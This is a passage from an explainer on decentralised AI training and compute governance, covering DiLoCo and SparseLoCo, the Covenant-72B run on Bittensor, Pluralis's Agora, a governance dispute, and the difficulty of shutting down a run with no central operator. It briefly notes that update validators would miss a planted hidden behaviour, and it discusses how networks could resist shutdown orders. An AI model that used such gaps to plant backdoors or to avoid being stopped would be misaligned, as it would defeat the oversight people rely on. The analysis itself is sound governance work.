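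AI gives the United States some stronger reasons to share. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and American developers already depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Belfield adds that a rival would fear a surprise attack less from a joint project, because it would be hard to secretly persuade several allies to take part in the attack. That could make the rival less likely to respond to the project with sabotage or force.

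The promise to renegotiate may be harder to get this time. In the 1960s all sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was giving up influence it expected to lose anyway. A government that expects AI to widen its lead has less reason to do so. Forethought replies that allies who feared losing all influence would also threaten more, including refusing to supply chip-making equipment. They would have to make these threats together, as European countries did when they negotiated over Intelsat as a bloc, and make them before the United States has enough chips to go on without them.

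## Can many small owners pool their chips to train strong models?

Universities, small firms and hobbyists own many AI chips that sit idle for part of the day. By training a model together over the internet, they could do without a government grant or a hyperscaler's permission. This already works on a modest scale. In March 2026, one network of contributors announced a 72-billion-parameter model that does about as well on standard tests as a model Meta released in 2023. But the training run used only about 1/200 of 10²⁶ FLOP, and each contributor needed chips worth roughly $300,000.

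### Distributed and decentralised training

People often use "distributed training" and "decentralised training" interchangeably, but Kryś and colleagues argue that they should mean different things. In distributed training, one organisation trains a model across several distant sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many independent owners contribute chips and no central organisation coordinates them.

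The methods that let small owners pool their chips can spread control over computing power, but they also let large companies link their own sites and concentrate it. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a hyperscaler that cannot get ten gigawatts of electricity in one place and could use ten one-gigawatt sites instead. Distributed training thus helps the largest owners keep growing. Kryś and colleagues also expect hyperscalers to copy any useful method that the small networks invent, so better methods alone will not close the gap between them.

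No training system was fully decentralised as of 2025, according to Kryś and colleagues. A training run can be centralised because one server combines everyone's work or because one organisation decides who does what. The most prominent start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million between them, which Anthropic would spend on compute in three and a half days at the price in its original deal with SpaceX.

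### Why slow links are the obstacle

The usual way to train on many chips is data parallelism. Each group of chips gets its own copy of the model and a different share of the data. At each step, every group computes how its copy's parameters should change, and the groups average these changes so that the copies stay identical. Inside a data centre, this averaging takes a fraction of a second.

A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. The changes contain one 32-bit number for every parameter, and they have to travel out and back. Over a link of b bits a second, the largest model that peers (the contributors to a run) can synchronise in t seconds has

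N = b × t / (2 × 32)

parameters. With 60 megabits a second and ten minutes, that is 6 × 10⁷ × 600 / 64, or a little under 600 million. The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would need about 30 hours for a single step, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Epoch AI works out that DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take eight days per step and about 5,000 years in all.

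Contributors' chips also run at different speeds, contributors can leave without notice, and some may cheat. Epoch AI thinks good engineering can handle these problems and that bandwidth is the harder one.

### Synchronising less often and sending less

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes peers synchronise less often. Each peer starts from the shared model and trains alone for H steps. It then sends only the total change:

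Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

Here θ is the shared model's parameters at the start of the round, and θᵣ is peer r's parameters after its H steps. In the simplest version, the network averages the differences θ − θᵣ and subtracts the average from θ. Suppose one parameter starts at 5.0 and two peers move it to 4.6 and 4.8. The differences are 0.4 and 0.2, their average is 0.3, and the new shared value is 4.7.

Synchronising every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the data sent over the links to a five-hundredth, and the DiLoCo paper found only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of peers, because their copies of the model diverge between synchronisations. Going from one peer to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates this trend to a factor of six at 10,000 peers. That is a large loss, but a network with enough chips could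 make up for it.

The start-up Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens. It chose the contributors itself and had at most 14 at once, each with eight H100s. The contributors trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent more than eight minutes synchronising, so their chips were computing about 82% of the time, according to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026).

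Lidin and colleagues used a newer method, SparseLoCo, which also shrinks each message. A peer sends only its largest changes, rounds them heavily, and keeps a record of what it left out:

Δ̂ᵣ = Q(Top-k(βeᵣ + Δᵣ))

eᵣ′ = βeᵣ + Δᵣ − Δ̂ᵣ

θ′ = θ − α(Δ̂₁ + Δ̂₂ + … + Δ̂_R) / R

In the first line, eᵣ is the record of changes that peer r has not yet sent, and β (0.95 in this run) gradually shrinks old entries. Top-k keeps the k largest values, and Q rounds each of them to 2 bits. The second line stores whatever the peer did not send in the record for the next round. The third line averages the messages from all R peers and updates the shared model, with α setting the size of the update.

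The record, known as error feedback, keeps small but steady changes from getting lost. Suppose a parameter should move by 0.01 every round, but the peer sends only changes above 0.05. Without the record, the peer would never send anything for that parameter. The record lets the unsent amount build up from 0.01 to 0.0195, then 0.0285, until it passes 0.05 in the sixth round.

SparseLoCo divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends 64 values from each. Each value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Since the peers also train separately for 30 steps between exchanges, they send about 4,400 times less data than they would by exchanging full updates after every step.

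### Covenant-72B

The model came from Bittensor, a network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, for doing AI work. Bittensor keeps its accounts on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The company Covenant AI organised the run and announced the result on 10 March 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). Anyone with the right hardware could join without approval.

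At least 70 peers took part at some point. The organisers counted at most 20 in any round, and 16.9 on average. The peers trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times INTELLECT-1's total. Participation was lower than the organisers had planned, and they had to extend the training schedule halfway through.

"The right hardware" meant at least eight Nvidia B200 chips per peer. Every peer holds the whole model, and training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the parameter itself, its changes and the software's running averages. For 72 billion parameters that is about 1.15 terabytes, most of the memory in eight B200s. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the price of such a peer at about $50 an hour in mid-2026. He works on a competing system, but he makes a fair point that a network that lets anyone join is not very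 open if almost nobody can afford to.

Each round had 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues give this figure for links of at most 500 megabits a second down and 110 up, which is hard to reconcile with the size of the messages. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is still about 2 gigabytes. At those speeds, sending one takes over two minutes and downloading 19 others takes about ten. Either the peers had faster links or much of the transfer happened while the chips were computing. If downloads had added ten minutes to each round, the chips would have been busy about two-thirds of the time, which is still workable.

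A network of strangers also has to decide whose work to accept. Covenant AI's system, Gauntlet, uses a program called a validator:

1. The validator measures the model's error on a small batch of text, applies one peer's update, and measures the error again. A useful update lowers it.
2. It does this for only some of the peers each round, and keeps a long-term ranking of them, much like a ranking of chess players.
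3. It gives each peer its own share of the data to train on. If an update helps more on other data than on the peer's own share, the peer has probably copied someone else's work and gets a negative score.
4. Every round, it picks the best-scoring peers. The system scales their updates to a similar size, so that no single one can dominate the average.

About 24 peers submitted updates in a typical round, and the updates from 17 of them counted. These checks can catch lazy or broken peers. They would be a weaker defence against someone who planted a hidden behaviour in the model, because an update can do that and still lower the error on ordinary text.

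Lidin and colleagues compare the finished model with INTELLECT-1 and with two models that single organisations trained in ordinary clusters, LLM360 K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
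| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 44.8 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 71.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 77.4 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 43.8 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 70.3 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
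| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 63.3 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B beats INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests, K2 on three and LLaMA-2-70B on two. It used a little over half of LLaMA-2-70B's training compute. Lidin and colleagues suspect that their model's losses are mostly due to its data and training recipe, not the slow links. Data and recipe could also explain its wins, since the teams used different data. The comparison shows that training over the internet need not ruin a model of this size, but it is little evidence of whether such a model could compete with those of 2026.

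The approach does not look cheap either. At the average number of peers, a round covers about 200 million tokens, so the run needs about 5,500 rounds, or 80 days without interruptions. Over that time, two dozen peers at $50 an hour each would cost about $2.3 million. The same number of operations on a rented H100 cluster, at 40% of top speed and $2.50 an hour per chip, would cost about $800,000. These rough figures suggest that someone who only wanted the model would have done better to rent a cluster.

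### Splitting the model among smaller owners

Owners with only one or two chips can take part if each holds just a piece of the model. A language model is a stack of layers, so one peer can run the first few layers on a piece of text and pass the intermediate results to a peer that holds the next few. With this method, called pipeline parallelism, peers must exchange data for every piece of text rather than once a round, so compression matters even more.

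Cruz describes a test of this on a 100-billion-parameter model. His team at Macrocosmos, which also works on Bittensor, rented 48 single A100 chips (the generation before the H100) in five American data centres and divided the model into 16 stages, with three chips per stage. Compression shrank the messages between stages 64-fold, from about 141 megabytes to 2.2. During training phases the system ran about 65% as fast as it would have with all the chips in one place, and a participant could join for as little as $1.25 an hour.

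Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its training run was much smaller. The team stopped it after two days to save money, having trained on 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens a second, the run would have needed almost four years to reach 1.1 trillion. The team also chose all the hardware itself, so the run did not test training with unreliable strangers.

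*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40-day run by the company Pluralis in which 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, so the system sent each piece of text through whichever machines were free, favouring fast ones and skipping any that had failed. Newcomers spent 400 steps only receiving updates and another 100 warming up before their work counted, because a machine with an out-of-date copy of the model would have set back the others' training. In smaller experiments, training got worse once fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging.

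The run reached 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster and ended with nearly the same error as a conventional run. This engineering success is probably the best evidence so far that ordinary owners can take part. But the whole run took only about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, which 19 H100s could have done in the same 40 days for about $45,000. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time would need more than a million similar contributors, even if the system stayed equally efficient.

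A more radical approach gives each peer a piece of the model that it can train without waiting for the others. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a version in which each worker needs only a few gigabytes of memory. Toth and Oprisa have so far tested it only on very small models, and in their simulations quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of updates arrived in time.

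Scattered chips work much better for a later stage of training, in which a model learns from its own practice answers. Generating those answers takes most of the computing, and the machines doing it need to exchange little data with one another. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, using four times as much compute to generate answers as to update the model. However, Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, for unclear reasons. Prime Intellect then trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional cluster.

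### Will pooled training catch up?

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models, such as Grok 4. Decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about 5-fold. If both trends held, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20/5 = 4 each year and close after t years, when

1,000 = 4ᵗ

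t = ln 1,000 / ln 4 ≈ 5.0

Epoch AI gives five and a half years. Rounding could explain the difference, since a gap of 2,000 instead of 1,000 would give 5.5 years. The crossing would come at the end of 2030 under the first figure and in the middle of 2031 under Epoch AI's.

The estimated catch-up time depends more on the growth rate than on the exact gap. The figure of 20-fold a year comes from a 600,000-fold rise since 2020. If that rise took five full years, the rate was closer to 14-fold a year, and catching up would take more than six and a half years.

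Epoch AI does not expect decentralised runs to catch up this decade. It thinks the methods could probably work at frontier scale, but doubts that the networks can gather enough chips. Frontier developers have little reason to contribute theirs, since they can build more efficient data centres. That leaves smaller owners, and Epoch uses two earlier projects to judge how much those might provide:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. In 100 days that would add up to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of 10²⁶. Kryś and colleagues warn that the figure does not carry over directly, because training a model is a different kind of work.
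- Bitcoin's network uses equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI data centres could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have been a frontier run in 2025.

Epoch AI concludes from these that today's networks could grow to between 30 and 3,000 times their current size. Growth at the low end would leave them far below the frontier, and reaching the high end would require someone to pay for the chips. Folding@home relied on goodwill, while Bitcoin pays its contributors, so a training network would probably need a model that earned a great deal of money to reach Bitcoin's size. Even then, its model would be somewhat weaker than one trained with the same compute in a single cluster.

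Training runs in 2026 seem to be growing more slowly than the trend. Covenant-72B was already under way when Epoch published its forecast, and 20-fold growth from there would mean a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B were both much smaller runs than Covenant-72B. In April, BlockEden.xyz described a plan by Covenant AI's successors on Bittensor to train a model with a trillion parameters. Unless the organisers split the model among peers, each peer would need about 90 B200 chips, worth around $3 million, so mainly companies could take part.

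A single donor can still support a larger training run than many small owners pooling their chips. When Marin began training its 535-billion-parameter model on chips donated by one foundation, Open Athena called the run the largest ever conducted live and in the open. Training on the planned 18 trillion tokens takes about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B did. A researcher who wants a strong open model may not mind relying on one donor.

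Pooled training could be useful even if it doesn't produce frontier models. Kryś and colleagues point to data that owners will not hand over to a developer, such as car sensor readings and private conversations. Several hospitals could each train a shared model on their own patients' records and share only the changes to the model. They might get a better medical model than a frontier developer could, with far less compute. Countries could also train a model together this way without sending their data abroad.

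### Who governs a network that nobody owns?

Bittensor consists of "subnets", each of which pays for one kind of AI work. Covenant AI ran three of them, including Subnet 3, where the peers trained Covenant-72B. It left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, a month after announcing the model. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor's promise that no single entity controlled it was "a lie". The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that he accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, of controlling the network and punishing Covenant AI. Steeves responded the next day in a post, which The Block covered in *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

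| Dare's accusation | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended the token payments to Covenant AI's subnets | He has no power to do that. He sold some of his own tokens in the subnets because they were not running, and any holder's trades affect payments |
| He took away the team's control of its community channels | He stopped Dare for a time from deleting honest criticism, then restored the ability |
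| He withdrew support for the subnets' infrastructure on his own authority | He was not sure what this meant |
| He timed large, visible token sales to put pressure on the team | The sales were under 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams |

Steeves did not answer the broader charge that he controlled the three-person group with power over the network's software. The network's own documents support part of it. Bittensor's *Governance* states that there is no voting on the blockchain, and that three keys, all belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, authorise upgrades and other privileged operations. This shows that the network's contributors had no formal vote on its rules, but it does not prove that Steeves directed the other key holders.

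Both men could be partly right about payments. TAO Daily's *A Lot Has Been Happening in Bittensor Lately, Let's Unpack Them* reports that in June the foundation stopped payments to subnets with no active contributors. So the foundation can cut off a subnet, even if Steeves could not do so alone in April. In TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search*, Steeves announces that he has stepped down as the foundation's head and admits that the blockchain is not fully decentralised, because the foundation still pays for infrastructure and runs key machines.

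Bittensor's *Governance Plan* would add a second check. Two of three key holders would have to approve a change, which would then go ahead unless a majority of up to 32 other members voted to cancel it within a day or two. Half of the 32 seats would go to the largest long-term investors and half to the owners of the most valuable subnets. Supplying chips would not earn anyone a seat, and only a hand-picked group of up to 20 could propose changes. The plan was not yet in force when Bittensor updated the page in August. It would make abuse by the foundation harder, but it would give investors and subnet owners more control than the network's many small contributors.

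The dispute hurt people who had no part in it. TAO lost 15% of its value within two hours of the announcement, and contributors are paid in tokens. MEXC's *Bittensor Co-Founder Apologizes as Covenant AI Exit Sends $TAO Crashing* (2026) reports that Steeves apologised for the losses on 11 April and that contributors were already reviving the three subnets from Covenant AI's open code. The finished model also remained available, since Covenant AI had released it under an open licence.

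Contributors to Pluralis's system would find it harder to leave and continue without the company, because each holds only one of the model's seven stages and could not take the whole model with them. The designers want to make it impossible to extract the complete model, since a model that nobody can copy could earn money for everyone who trained it. Covenant-72B's peers all had complete copies, which gave them much more protection against their organisers but no way to charge for the result.

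### Stopping a run that has no centre

Training across many sites weakens rules aimed at large clusters. It could also leave nobody a government could order to stop a dangerous run or switch off a dangerous model.

A government can stop an ordinary training run by ordering the data centre's owner to disconnect the chips. Kryś and colleagues describe a fully decentralised network in which the peers would admit newcomers, check one another's work and share out the tasks themselves. If some dropped out, the rest would reorganise and continue. A network could run a finished model in the same way. Developers in the field recognise this "no off-switch" problem, but as of 2025 they had no clear solution.

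Today's networks can still be shut down at central points. Covenant-72B's peers exchanged their updates through storage rented from the American company Cloudflare, and they depended on the validator to choose whose work counted. Pluralis ran the program that admitted contributors to its network, and only its own machines did the averaging. Avraham and colleagues say that the run "was not decentralized". An order to Cloudflare or Pluralis would probably have stopped the run that relied on it, or at least interrupted it for a long time.

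Developers hope to remove these central parts. Avraham and colleagues want a system that works with no central coordinator, and Cruz plans to let strangers contribute to later versions of his. If they succeed, no company will be able to cut off a contributor it dislikes, and courts will have no single company to issue orders to. Authorities could still target the payments, since few people would run $50-an-hour machines without pay, but that would work less well against volunteers who believed in the project.

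A network's software could be designed to shut the network down unless several independent key holders renewed their approval every week, as in the designs for licensed chips. Pluralis's system already has parts of this. Each contributor's machine shuts itself down when it detects certain faults, and the admission program checks that newcomers are running the approved software. But software on someone else's computer is easier to change than a secure chip. Contributors who disagreed with a shutdown could start a new network without the rule, especially if each of them had a full copy of the model. Giving everyone a full copy best protects contributors from their organisers, but it would also make a shutdown harder to enforce.

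Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall, but suggest judging it by how much risk it adds beyond what people can already do. By that standard the added risk is small today, because anyone with about $800,000 can rent enough compute to match the largest pooled training run, and stronger open-weight models are free to download. The added risk would be much larger if a network that no one could shut down produced models within about a year of the frontier.
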